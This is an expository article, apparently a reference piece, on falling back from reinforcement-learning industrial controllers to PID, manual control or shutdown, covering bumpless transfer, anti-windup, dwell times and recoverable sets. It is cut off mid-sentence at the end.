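# Fallback to manual and conventional control when learned controllers are disabled

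## What is left when a learned controller is switched off

Factories, power stations, waterworks and large buildings run on automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and controllers operate valves, pumps, fans and breakers to keep these at the desired levels. Engineers have traditionally written the controllers' rules by hand, an approach called *conventional control*. Some plants, buildings and grids now also use *learned controllers*, which learn their rules from data or in a simulator. A common training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the outcome and shifts towards the actions that score well.

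Operators sometimes have to switch off a learned controller because an intruder may have tampered with it, its server has failed, or the plant has moved into conditions unlike any the controller was trained on. Whatever takes over is the *fallback*. It has to take over without jolting the plant, it may need operators to do work they have not done for years, and it may have to start during a cyberattack. Very few published studies observe a learned controller being taken out of service in a running plant, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from older automation, simulated plants, and companies that lost their computers to attackers.

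### The layers of plant control

In a steam-heated vessel of liquid, a thermometer sends its reading to a controller, which compares it with a target temperature, the *setpoint*, and sends an *actuator command* to the steam valve. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this combination of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment.

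Most such loops are PID loops, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manufacturer's manual for the control functions inside plant instruments, explains the three parts. The proportional part responds at once to the error, which is the current gap between temperature and setpoint. The integral part responds to the error's size and how long it has lasted, so a small error that persists will eventually move the valve. The derivative part responds to where the error seems to be heading, which helps with temperatures because the measurement lags well behind changes in the steam. Three numbers, called gains, set how strongly each part acts. Technicians often find them by trial and error, raising the gain until the loop starts to oscillate and then cutting it by about half, as Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) describe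 in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating and cooling systems.

Loops can also be nested. If the pressure in the steam main drops, the vessel receives less heat, but the temperature loop responds only after the liquid has cooled. In Rosemount's worked example of a steam heater, a second loop uses a flow meter to hold the steam flow at a setpoint set by the temperature loop. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes the general pattern, cascade control, in which a slow outer loop determines the setpoint of a fast inner one.

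The loops run on two main kinds of industrial computer. A programmable logic controller (PLC) usually controls one machine or one part of a process, and it also runs sequence logic, such as a rule that the drain may open only after the pump has stopped. A distributed control system (DCS) connects many controllers across a site. As NIST describes it, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to field controllers, each of which operates its own actuators using its own sensor readings. Operators watch the readings on control-room screens and can change setpoints there.

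Larger plants often add *advanced process control* above the loops. This is typically model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict its behavior and choose control actions that respect its limits. The layers work at different speeds. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) puts economic decisions about setpoints at intervals of hours or days, while the bottom layer acts within seconds to absorb fast disturbances.

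A safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. On the vessel, it would shut a second steam valve if the liquid got too hot. NIST notes that designers historically kept such systems physically separate from ordinary control, but some modern products combine the two.

### Setpoints or actuator commands

A learned controller can enter this stack at several levels. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish controllers that adjust the gains of an existing PID loop, those that write setpoints for the loop to follow, those that work with model predictive control, and those that replace the loop and command the actuators directly, in which case "the PID block disappears".

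If the learned controller on the vessel only chooses setpoints for a PID loop, it might lower the target temperature when steam is expensive. It updates the setpoint once in many cycles of the PID loop. If operators switch it off, the PID loop keeps holding the temperature at the last setpoint. That setpoint may be a poor choice by the next day, and the plant loses some efficiency. If the learned controller instead reads the thermometer and positions the valve directly, switching it off leaves the valve where it was. If colder liquid then flows in, the temperature falls and nothing corrects it, unless engineers have kept a PID loop tuned and ready to take over.

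The mode table in the Rosemount manual shows the same difference. An outside computer can drive the PID function by writing either the setpoint (RemoteCascade mode) or the output that goes to the valve (RemoteOutput mode). In both modes a timer, called a *watchdog*, checks that fresh values keep arriving. When the values stop, RemoteCascade drops to Automatic, where the loop keeps controlling and an operator may enter the setpoint. RemoteOutput drops to Manual, where nothing corrects the valve until an operator enters a new output. The manual is a quarter of a century old and covers ordinary supervisory computers, but the same logic applies to learned controllers because the timer works the same way whatever program produced the values.

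The boundary between the two cases is less clear in practice. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues find that replacement "is rarely total". In an energy-storage system they discuss, a conventional low-level controller adapts each of the learned controller's actions to the system's limits. A layer like that would stop the steam valve from opening too far but would not hold the vessel at temperature, so it is only part of a fallback.

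When a learned controller only adjusts the gains of a conventional loop, switching it off leaves the loop running with the last gains it received. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, treat the PID gains as the weights of a very small neural network and let training start from gains that engineers already trust. The result is an ordinary PID controller with a handful of readable numbers, and going back means restoring the old ones. They contrast this with a full neural-network controller, whose stabilising properties are a black box. They also warn that changing the gains at every time step makes the loop's stability harder to analyse, even when each set of gains would be stable alone. That is a good reason to fall back to the last approved gains rather than those in force when the learned controller stopped.

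In many designs, conventional control loops should still be running after a learned controller is switched off. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reports that PID controllers dominate the lowest layer of control and that many reinforcement-learning methods augment them instead of replacing them. But learned controllers are most attractive where conventional loops do badly, and a plant of this kind may have no good automatic loop to return to. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a chemical reactor with changing behaviour in which PID control failed to hold the product concentration and learned controllers succeeded. At a distillation column of the Japanese company ENEOS Materials, a learned controller now sets two valves that the conventional systems had struggled to optimise, according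 to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Operators had adjusted those valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

### The order of fallbacks

Five fallbacks are possible, and they differ in what they need.

| Fallback | Equipment | Measurements | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | A working server and a clean stored copy of the older version | Every input that the model saw in training | An engineer who can load and check it |
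| Conventional automatic control | PLC or DCS with tuned loops, working actuators | The few readings that each loop uses | Operators in their normal supervising role |
| Remote manual control | Control-room screens, the plant network, a PLC or DCS that passes commands on | Trustworthy readings on the screens | Operators who know the process and can attend to it continuously |
| Local manual control | Handwheels or switches at the equipment, safe access to them | Gauges at the equipment or portable instruments | Enough staff on site, with radios or telephones |
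| Safe shutdown | The safety system, or valves that staff can close in a known order | The safety system's own sensors | Nobody for an automatic trip, a crew for the restart |

The options are ordered roughly from least to most disruptive. People do more of the work at each step from conventional control to local manual control. The need for computers falls less steadily. Remote manual control needs more of them than conventional control does, because the operator's commands pass through the screens and the plant network as well as the PLC or DCS. Returning to an earlier model is the smallest change, and it helps when the newest version is at fault. It does not help when the server has failed, and conditions outside the newest version's training are probably outside the earlier version's too.

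Conventional controllers differ in how closely they hold a setpoint. For room temperature, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give a swing of at least 1.1 °C with a simple on/off thermostat, a smaller swing with proportional-integral control, and one below 0.28 °C when a derivative term is added. An office that falls back to on/off control stays comfortable enough, but whether the steam-heated vessel could tolerate the same swing depends on its contents.

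Manual control is more limited. NIST notes that some processes need automatic controllers because people may be unable to meet the timing requirements reliably. For those processes, the two manual options in the table are unavailable. Even when processes are slow, an operator who can manage one vessel's valve for a shift would struggle to manage forty.

Safe shutdown works well for the vessel because the steam valve closes and the liquid cools. The contents may set solid, which is a nuisance but seldom a danger. In other systems, stopping can itself cause harm. NIST describes how the loss of a communications network could take a large generating unit offline, unbalance the grid and black out a wide area, affecting refineries, water treatment and pipelines. It says systems whose failure has large consequences often need redundant controls or the ability to keep running in a degraded state.

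The usable fallbacks also depend on the *time budget*, the time between losing good control and reaching a physical limit. Operators can send someone to the handwheel when a large vessel would take an hour to overheat, but they have to rely on automatic control or the safety system when a small one would overheat in two minutes.

### What operators can still trust

The reason for the withdrawal matters as much as the design, because it determines which parts of the plant the fallback can rely on.

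The mildest case is a lost service. The server crashes or the link to a supplier's cloud goes down, and the watchdog detects that values have stopped. The vessel is close to its normal temperature and its thermometer and PLC still work, so conventional control can take over. A fault is harder to handle when the fallback also depends on the broken part. If the vessel's only thermometer fails, the learned controller and the PID loop both lose their input, and the Rosemount function switches to Manual as soon as its input has a bad status. The plant then skips conventional control, and the operator needs another way to know the temperature. A broken network, by contrast, disables remote manual control, but a PLC wired directly to the thermometer and the valve can keep conventional control running.

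When conditions are out of distribution, or unlike those the controller was trained on, the equipment may be working perfectly, but operators can no longer assume that the plant is near its usual state. The watchdog gives no warning, because the learned controller still sends values on time, even though they are bad. By the time the controller is switched off, the vessel may be far from its setpoint with the valve wide open. The same conditions can also strain the conventional loops. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes an AI supervisor that proposes setpoints to fixed PID loops on a simulated distillation column. The loops' gains are tuned at a single operating point and do not extrapolate to feed rates 20% higher or lower. This was a deliberate choice, and the paper calls it the expected result of such tuning. Engineers therefore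 can't assume that conventional control will be safe in all conditions. They know its weaknesses better than the learned controller's, but they still have to test it under unusual conditions.

Compromise is the worst case, because operators must doubt equipment that seems to work. How far the doubt extends depends on how far the intruder got:

- If the intruder reached only the learned controller's server, cutting its connection leaves the loops in charge. Any setpoints and gains that it wrote earlier are still in them, so someone has to compare these with a saved record. Upper and lower limits on the setpoint, which the Rosemount function enforces itself, restrict the damage in the meantime.
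- If the intruder is on the plant network, the control-room screens may show false readings. Remote manual control then becomes dangerous, since the operator would be steering the vessel by a temperature that may be invented. A loop wired straight to its thermometer and valve may still be sound.
- If the intruder has altered the PLC, conventional control itself is suspect, and so is remote manual control, whose commands pass through the same device. That leaves the handwheel, the gauge on the vessel and the safety system, provided that the safety system really is separate.

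Learned controllers can blur these boundaries. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, notes that some modern PLCs already run small trained models. In such a device, the model and its fallback share the same hardware. Spare equipment offers less protection than it seems to, because an attack that works on one server will probably work on an identical backup. NIST says that redundancy in widely spread control systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

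Operators may also lose a working learned controller through their own decision. During an attack on a company's office computers, they may *isolate* the operational technology, which means cutting it off from other networks, suppliers and the internet. A learned controller that runs in a supplier's cloud then becomes unavailable. Only the service is lost, and the sensors and control loops probably still work. But operators now have reason to suspect everything else, and the supplier's engineers can no longer log in to help.

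The cause may not be obvious from the control room. A vessel that is too hot with its valve too far open could mean a failed sensor, an unfamiliar feed, a bad model or an intruder. Reading the gauge on the vessel is an easy first check. If it matches the screen, the thermometer and the network can probably be trusted, and the PID loop is worth trying. If they differ, more automation based on the same thermometer will make things worse, and someone has to stay at the valve.

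## Control theory: switching controllers without a jump

Suppose the gauge on the vessel agrees with the screen, and the operator switches the steam valve from the learned controller to the PID loop. The loop may have sat idle for months. Unless engineers have prepared it for the switch, its first command can be far from the valve's current position, and a sudden move of a quarter of the valve's travel disturbs the vessel and everything else on the same steam main. Control engineers call a switch without such a jump *bumpless transfer*. Most bumpless transfer methods were developed for switching between an operator and a PID loop, but they also work with learned controllers because they use only the valve's position, regardless of which program set it.

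A jump at switchover is mainly a problem with learned controllers that command actuators directly. A loop that receives setpoints from a learned controller keeps running throughout, so its internal values stay current.

### How an idle loop drifts

Many industrial loops use only the proportional and integral parts of PID. Such a PI loop follows two equations:

u = Kp·e + I

dI/dt = (Kp/Ti)·e

Here u is the command to the valve in percent open, e is the error (setpoint minus measured temperature), Kp is the gain, and I is the integral term, which accumulates past error. The integral time Ti sets how fast I changes. If the error stays constant, I takes Ti seconds to add as much as the proportional term contributes.

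While the loop controls the valve, feedback limits the integral term, I. If the vessel is cold, I rises, the valve opens, the vessel warms and the error shrinks. Once the loop is out of service, it no longer moves the valve, and the integral term keeps accumulating an error it can no longer affect. Engineers call this *windup*. It also happens when the loop is in charge but the valve is already fully open, because asking for more changes nothing. *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, a university lecture (Sala, 2023), describes a disconnected integrator as unstable and treats both cases as the same instability. Preventing it is called anti-windup when a valve has hit its limit, and bumpless transfer when a controller changes mode or recovers from a failure.

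Suppose the loop on the steam-heated vessel has a gain of 2% of valve travel per °C and an integral time of 300 seconds, and its integral term stood at 35% when the learned controller took over. The learned controller holds the valve at 62% and keeps the vessel 1.5 °C below the loop's setpoint, perhaps because it has learned to save steam. The idle loop's integral term therefore climbs by 0.6 points a minute. In less than two hours the loop's output would reach 100%, and after an eight-hour shift its integral term would have grown by 288 points. If an operator then switched to the loop, the valve would open fully and stay open until the vessel had been too hot for long enough to bring the integral term back down.

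Engineers can freeze the idle loop's calculation, which stops the drift but leaves an old value in memory. If the vessel's integral term stays frozen at 35%, the loop's first command after the switch is 2 × 1.5 + 35 = 38%. The valve opening drops by 24 points even though the vessel is already too cold.

### Starting the loop where the valve is

The simplest remedy is to choose the integral term at the moment of the switch so that the loop's output equals the valve's present position:

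I = u_actual − Kp·e

For the vessel this gives 62 − 3 = 59%. The first command is 62%, and the integral term then opens the valve by 0.6 points a minute to remove the remaining 1.5 °C error. McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the same rule from a dictionary of the International Society of Automation, but warns that the definition omits details such as the direction in which the valve acts. If the loop has a derivative term, the calculation must subtract that term's contribution too.

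Industrial equipment often includes a calculation that prevents a jump when a loop switches from manual to automatic control. According to Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, the PID instruction in its controllers calculates the integral term needed to match the operator's command. If the loop has no integral action, the instruction adjusts a fixed offset instead.

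Setting the integral term once requires the software to recognise every event that could cause a jump, including a change of gains. *Back-calculation* avoids this by correcting the idle loop all the time. It adds a second term to the integral equation:

dI/dt = (Kp/Ti)·e + (1/Tt)·(u_actual − u)

The new term moves the loop's output u towards the valve's actual position at a rate set by the tracking time Tt. If the vessel's loop starts 24 points too low and Tt is 30 seconds, the gap shrinks to about 9 points after 30 seconds and 3 points after a minute. The output settles Tt·Kp·e/Ti = 0.3 points above the valve's position, where the new term balances the error of 1.5 °C that keeps raising the integral term. A jump of 0.3 points is too small to matter for most valves.

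Engineers commonly set the tracking time equal to the integral time. The loops in the cow-barn ventilation example of *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) follow this rule, with times between 350 and 1,050 seconds. For the vessel, the rule would give 300 seconds, which leaves a jump of 3 points, and the stale value would take about a quarter of an hour to fade. The rule suits loops that are controlling the process and occasionally hit a valve limit. Even for those loops, Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, found that the best tracking time for recovering from a disturbance was always shorter than the integral time. They also cite older work showing that a very short tracking time resets the controller too quickly and badly degrades its performance. This matters less for an idle loop, because its integral term isn't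 affecting the process. Engineers can therefore choose a much shorter tracking time for a fallback than for ordinary anti-windup.

A different way of writing the controller removes most of the problem. In the *incremental* form, also called the velocity form, the loop computes only the change since its last calculation and adds it to the last command:

u(k) = u(k−1) + Kp·[e(k) − e(k−1)] + (Kp·Ts/Ti)·e(k)

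Here k counts the calculations and Ts is the time between them. The loop stores its last command, so it needs no separate integral term that could become outdated. If the stored command matches the valve's actual position of 62% and the loop runs once a second, its first command with a steady error is 62.01%. Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues chose this form for the code published in *Reference Implementation of the PID Controller* because it handles windup and mode changes without special checks. They wrote the code partly because many commercial PID controllers lack features needed in practice.

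The details still need testing, because the printed code can take over from another controller in two ways. If the software passes in the valve's position as a manual command, the loop stores its current proportional contribution and the switch causes no jump. If the software uses the code's tracking mode, the loop sets the stored contribution to zero and adds the full Kp·e to the tracked value. On the vessel, the loop's output would then jump by 3 points to 65%.

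Tracking is simple to set up when a learned controller has a single PID fallback. In MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer*, an example for simulation software, the idle PID block receives the other controller's output through a tracking input. AI-OPS's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the documentation for a product that runs learned controllers in industrial plants, likewise recommends that the fallback's output should track the learned controller's whenever the learned controller is in charge. Tracking is harder in a plant with many alternative controllers. Yamé and Kinnaert note that putting a strong tracking loop around every idle controller becomes cumbersome as the number of controllers grows, and that the internal dynamics of some controllers limit how strong the tracking can be.

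A command that is continuous at the switch can still change sharply just afterwards. Cheong and Safonov, in *Improved Bumpless Transfer with Slow-fast Controller Decomposition*, split each controller into a slow part, such as the integral term, and a fast part, such as a derivative term. At the switch, they clear the fast part's memory and set the slow part's memory to keep the command continuous. They simulated a switch from a PID controller that could not stabilise the plant to one that could. With no precautions, the command showed an extreme spike. An earlier method that guaranteed only continuity removed the jump but left a rapid swing just afterwards, while their reset removed the jump and smoothed the swing. The reset needs no model of the plant, which is useful when operators are switching because the plant has changed in an unknown way.

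### Moving the setpoint to meet the plant

After a matched start, the PI loop immediately begins correcting the 1.5 °C error. Operators may prefer to assess the situation before it makes any correction. With *setpoint tracking*, the idle loop's setpoint follows the measured temperature, so the error is zero at the switch. The loop then holds the vessel at that temperature until someone moves the setpoint back.

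Whether bumpless transfer includes matching the setpoint to the measurement depends on local habit. Brian Hrankowsky, the engineer whose question McMillan answers, reports that 99% of the people in the plants concerned assume the setpoint will match the measurement, and 1% expect the loop to act on the existing error. McMillan answers that every loop should start from the present command whatever its setpoint, and that setpoint tracking is optional and depends on the process and its operators. The choice matters a good deal for a fallback because tracking holds the vessel at its present temperature, which is sensible when a server has crashed and the vessel is fine, but a poor response when the learned controller has brought the vessel to a state it should not be in.

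Matching also works best when the plant is nearly steady. If the temperature is already falling quickly, a valve that stays at 62% lets it keep falling until the error is large enough for the loop to respond.

Kinnaert, Hanus and Henrotte (1987) extended the idea of working backwards from the actuator to controllers with many inputs and outputs, including nonlinear ones. In their *conditioning technique*, the idle controller computes the setpoint that would have produced the valve's actual position, and updates its memory as if that had been the setpoint. With its integral term at 35%, the vessel's PI loop would need an error of (62 − 35)/2 = 13.5 °C to command 62%, so it updates the integral term as if the setpoint were 12 °C higher than it is. As the integral term rises, the required error shrinks, and the updating stops when the integral term reaches 62%.

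For a PI loop, this is the same as back-calculation with Tt equal to Ti. When the loop takes over and the real setpoint returns, the proportional part adds 3 points, as it would after an ordinary setpoint change of 1.5 °C. Setpoint tracking removes this jump. The extra generality is useful when the fallback is more complex than a PI loop, such as an older multivariable controller with several internal memories.

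Hanus and Bogaerts (2001) list the usual conditions for the classical form of this technique: the controller must respond immediately to its input, and the backward calculation must be stable. Like all the methods so far, the technique also needs a measurement of what the actuator actually received. If the valve has stuck at 50% while the learned controller commands 62%, a loop that tracks the command starts from the wrong value.

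### Ramps and rate limits

Engineers can also let the two controllers' commands differ and limit how fast the valve moves. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the chilled-water valves of hotel air-conditioning. It decides every five minutes, and a fixed rule keeps each new command within 10 percentage points of the last one executed, "regardless of who issued it", so the limit still applies when control passes from one controller to another. A drop from 62% to 38% would take three decisions, through 52% and 42%. The design is sensible, but it has not been tested in a real handover, because the controller has run only in shadow mode on 104 units, where the software logs its commands without carrying them out.

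A rate limit spreads the jump over time without correcting its cause. The steam valve would still end up near 38% when the vessel needs more than 62%. The loop may also keep integrating while the limit holds the valve back, and wind up again. McMillan therefore combines rate limits with *external reset feedback*, in which the integral term follows the rate-limited output instead of the loop's unrestricted output. Caparroz and colleagues describe a more general scheme, which splits the controller into an immediate response and a part with memory, and corrects all of that memory, including for rate limits. It has no tracking time to tune, but the software must compute the controller's inverse, which can be difficult for complex controllers.

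Some designs switch controllers gradually by mixing their outputs in changing proportions. This works for a planned withdrawal, but not when the learned controller's server has crashed and produces no output, or when an attacker controls it and its output cannot be trusted. In those cases, the fallback has to start from the valve's last position or from a stored value.

Learned controllers that write setpoints need a smaller precaution. If the fallback's normal setpoint is 3 °C above the last one the learned controller wrote, and it is restored in a single step, the proportional part alone moves the steam valve by 6 points. Changing the setpoint gradually avoids this. So does the *setpoint weight* in Sundström and colleagues' code, which can exclude setpoint changes from the proportional part and leave them to the integral part.

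### Giving control back to a learned controller

Operators eventually want to return to the learned controller, but it has no integral term that they could set to make its command match the valve's position. Many learned controllers have no memory and compute each command from the current measurements alone, so they hold no value that could go stale or be adjusted before the switch. If the valve is at 62% and the controller's command is 70%, the command jumps when operators switch back.

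AI-OPS handles the switch back to the learned controller in training. The learned controller receives the final actuator command as an input, whichever controller issued it, so it can learn to continue from that command. The documentation describes this as usual practice and gives no measurements. The controller's output can still differ from the last command, so a smooth switch depends on whether training penalised large moves and included takeovers from a PID loop. A stricter design would have the learned controller output changes in valve position, as the incremental PI loop does. A rate limit helps in either case. AI-OPS also recommends a mode selector that allows the switch back only when the model is in a good state and its connection is valid.

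Some learned controllers have internal memory, usually a recurrent neural network that carries a list of numbers from one decision to the next. Engineers can't generally calculate which numbers would produce a command of 62%, as they can for an integral term, but they can rebuild the memory from recent history. The controller of Ali and colleagues uses a recurrent network that reads the last 20 steps of measurements, actions and rewards, or 100 minutes of operation. The software records the command that the valve received, so the history remains correct while another controller is operating the valve. A network with a longer memory would have to run alongside the fallback for a while, with its output disconnected, before it took over. In both cases the history would reflect how the fallback controls the valve, which may be unlike anything in the training data, so it is worth checking the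 network's proposed commands against the valve's position before the switch.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, used a learned controller on a fusion machine in China to hold the plasma, a hot electrically charged gas, at the right height. Without active control, any displacement grows exponentially, so there can be no gap between controllers. In more than ten experimental runs, the machine switched from its usual control system to the learned controller for a set window, which lasted 200 milliseconds in one example, and then switched back. In seven representative runs, the average position error inside the window was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, comparable to that of the usual PID controller, with less effort from the control coil.

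The usual PID controller there is incremental, which makes a smooth return easier. The tracking scores cover only the window itself, so the runs are better evidence that the switch is feasible than that it is smooth. An abrupt switch is also less of a problem with a magnetic coil than with a steam valve, because the coil's current cannot jump even if its voltage does.

Xing and colleagues also tested a version with an external integral term, which corrects lasting offsets caused by differences between the simulator and the machine. In simulation, this version cut one measure of accumulated tracking error by more than three-quarters. But engineers have to reset or track the integral term whenever the learned controller is idle, as they do in a PI loop.

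### When the last command came from an attacker

All the matching methods rely on the valve being in a reasonable position. Suppose an intruder has taken over the learned controller and opened the steam valve to 95%, and the vessel is now 5 °C too hot. The PI loop's proportional term reduces the steam demand by 10 points. To start smoothly from 95%, the loop must set its integral term to 105%, which cancels that correction.

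From there only the integral term closes the valve. With the error held at −5 °C, it does so by 2 points a minute, so the valve takes 16.5 minutes to return to 62%. In a real vessel the temperature would probably keep rising for some of that time. Each further degree would close the valve by another 2 points and speed up the integral term, so the valve would return sooner, but the vessel would be hotter. Setpoint tracking is worse still, because it sets the target to the excessive temperature. The error is then zero, and the loop holds the valve at 95% until the temperature changes again.

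The alternative is to start from a value the attacker did not choose and accept a jump. The table compares four ways to start the loop, with the error held at −5 °C.

| Starting point | First command | Sudden jump | Time until the valve is back at 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve's present position | 95% | None | 16.5 minutes |
| Valve's present position, with a forced ramp of 10 points a minute | 95% | None | 3.3 minutes |
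| Preset command of 62% | 62% | 33 points | Immediate |
| Last trusted integral term of 59%, with the present error | 49% | 46 points | Immediate, and the valve closes further |

In the last row, an old value helps, contrary to the earlier lesson about stale values. An integral term saved before the attack reflects how much steam the vessel normally needs, and the proportional term corrects for the present heat. How well the saved value works depends on the conditions when the software stored it. If the vessel's load has changed since then, the loop has to find the new balance. Engineers should also store the value where the learned controller cannot overwrite it.

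A jump can also cause problems. Suddenly closing a large steam valve raises pressure in the main and disturbs other users, and some equipment does not tolerate rapid cooling well. McMillan notes that sudden large changes work well only if they do not upset other systems, and that tight control of the supply pressure reduces the problem. A forced ramp is often a reasonable compromise. If steam flow is proportional to valve opening, the ramp in the table lets in only a fifth as much excess steam as the smooth start. Whether 3.3 minutes is fast enough depends on the time budget.

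The tracking time also affects how quickly a bad command carries over into the fallback controller. Within a minute and a half, an idle loop takes up roughly 31 of the attacker's 33 extra points if the tracking time is 30 seconds, but only about 9 if it is 300 seconds. The short setting that suits a routine handover therefore leaves operators very little time to notice an attack. One solution is to track quickly but only within a band of normal valve positions, so that the loop would follow the learned controller to 70% but not to 95%.

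A learned controller facing unfamiliar conditions can open the valve as far as an attacker could. The fallback therefore needs at least two kinds of start: a smooth one for when the service is lost, and a preset or ramped one for when the controller is withdrawn and the last command is suspect. A watchdog that detects missing values can safely trigger the smooth start only if the values were good until they stopped. None of these starts helps if an intruder has falsified the temperature reading, because the loop would then be correcting an error that doesn't exist.

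### Stability after the switch

Bumpless transfer concerns only the moment of switching. Afterwards, the PI loop must still be stable at the plant's current operating point, and the plant must be in a state from which the loop can recover it. Control theorists call the set of such states the controller's *region of attraction*. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) used two separately trained learned controllers on a pendulum mounted on a moving cart, one to swing the pendulum up and one to balance it. The handover worked in all their experiments because the swing-up controller brought the pendulum into the balancing controller's region of attraction. They also smoothed the commands to protect the hardware from rapid oscillation, but smoothing could not have made the handover work if the pendulum had been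 hanging down.

Repeated switching is a separate danger because it can destabilise a plant even if each controller would stabilise it alone, as Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026) point out in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*. Each controller may let a disturbance grow for a while before it shrinks, and if every switch comes during the growth, the disturbance keeps growing. The plant may alternate between controllers every few minutes if a monitor withdraws the learned controller whenever a reading looks odd and restores it as soon as the reading recovers.

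The standard protection is a *dwell time*, a minimum stay with each controller before the next switch. Nakamura and colleagues give a condition for how long it must be. They assume that under each controller the plant's deviation from its target, x, obeys

‖x(t)‖ ≤ κ·ρ^t·‖x(0)‖ + β·W

where t counts time steps. The number κ, which is at least 1, limits how much a deviation can grow at first. The number ρ, which is below 1, gives the fraction that remains after each further step. W is the largest possible outside disturbance, and β converts it into a deviation. A stay of τ steps multiplies the old deviation by at most κ·ρ^τ. This factor is below 1, so that deviations shrink from one switch to the next, if

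τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

In a plant where deviations can triple at first and then shrink by 10% a minute (κ = 3, ρ = 0.9), the dwell time must exceed 10.4 minutes, or 11 in whole minutes. Under the bound that Nakamura and colleagues derive for all later times, outside disturbances can produce deviations of up to about 52 times β·W with a dwell time of 11 minutes, but only about 5 times β·W with 22 minutes. A real plant may never reach these worst cases, but they suggest leaving a generous margin above the minimum dwell time.

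*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a similar condition in continuous time. The average time between switches must exceed ln ν/γ, where ν is the growth at each switch and γ is the rate of decay between switches. This threshold is 1.30 seconds for the paper's simulated system. Delays in the loop raise it, so a learned controller that communicates through a distant server needs more time between switches than one inside the plant. The instability in these simulations comes from repeatedly disturbing the controllers' internal states, which is another reason to keep those states matched while a controller is idle.

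A fallback can't apply the dwell time in both directions, because a plant whose learned controller has just failed can't wait 11 minutes to withdraw it. Nakamura and colleagues designed their rule for a program that keeps choosing the cheapest of several sound controllers, and it blocks every switch until the minimum stay is over. *Simplex* designs, which pair a high-performance controller with a simpler and more trustworthy one, suit a fallback better. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the dwell time governs only the return to the high-performance controller, so that controller can be withdrawn at once.

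Under this one-sided rule, the learned controller may run for only a moment before its next withdrawal, so the stay in fallback has to offset the initial growth under both controllers. This doubles the required time, to about 21 minutes in the example. The calculation also assumes that the learned controller would stabilise the plant if it ran without interruption. In an attack or in unfamiliar conditions it may not, and then no dwell time calculated from the formula applies. Engineers also rarely know κ and ρ for a neural network. They can estimate them in a simulator, but the estimates hold only for conditions that the simulator covers.

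In practice, designers require long minimum stays in a mode and set separate thresholds for losing and regaining control. Ali and colleagues' hotel controller loses control automatically when its measured violation rate reaches 0.60. It can regain control without an operator's decision only after at least five hours in shadow mode, and only if its predicted violation rate is below 0.40. The gap between the thresholds prevents a rate that hovers around 0.50 from triggering repeated switches.

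## Simulation: when to switch and whether the plant can be recovered

A switch to conventional control can be smooth and still come too late. For example, a learned controller might set the speed of a pump that fills a water tank supplying customers. If the controller fails while the tank is half full, a conventional level loop can take over and slow the pump long before the tank overflows, but if the water has already reached the rim, the tank will overflow even if the loop takes over smoothly from the pump's current speed. Researchers study this problem mostly in simulation, where they can overfill a tank as many times as they need.

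### The recoverable set

The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the fallback would keep the plant within its limits if it took over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with a maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If a is 1 m/s², that is 0.5 metres at 1 m/s and 2 metres at 2 m/s. A rover 1.5 metres from a wall is therefore recoverable at 1 m/s but not at 2 m/s, when it would hit the wall even if the fallback took over immediately.

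In general form, the recoverable set R is the largest set of states that satisfies two conditions:

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R

R contains no unsafe state

Here s is the present state, β(s) is the fallback's command in that state, and f gives the state one time step later. The conditions mean that the plant stays in R, and so stays safe, for as long as the fallback runs. The switching rule is therefore to withdraw the learned controller when its next command would take the plant out of R. An alarm set at the limit comes too late, because the plant leaves R before reaching the limit.

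*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers in a Simplex design need not do the same job. The fallback only has to keep the plant safe. The rover's fallback, for example, is a brake, which can stop the rover but not take it to its destination.

The recoverable set also changes with conditions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, calculated it for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Sharp left and right bends gave regions that overlapped but differed. A single region valid for every bend can contain only the states that all the regions share, so a monitor that used it would withdraw the learned controller earlier than necessary. Their program combines only the regions for the bends that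 the robot may meet while it recovers. In a process plant, the recoverable set would similarly depend on the feed rate or the number of pumps in service.

### The time budget

Suppose the learned controller fails and leaves the pump running too fast, so that 5 m³ more water flows into the tank each hour than customers take out. With 40 m³ of spare volume, the tank overflows after 40/5 = 8 hours, which is enough time to find the fault, ring a colleague and drive to the site. An optimiser that pumps at night, when electricity is cheap, may keep the tank nearly full. If only 4 m³ is spare, the same failure makes the tank overflow after 4/5 = 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes.

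Detection, decision and takeover all have to fit into that time:

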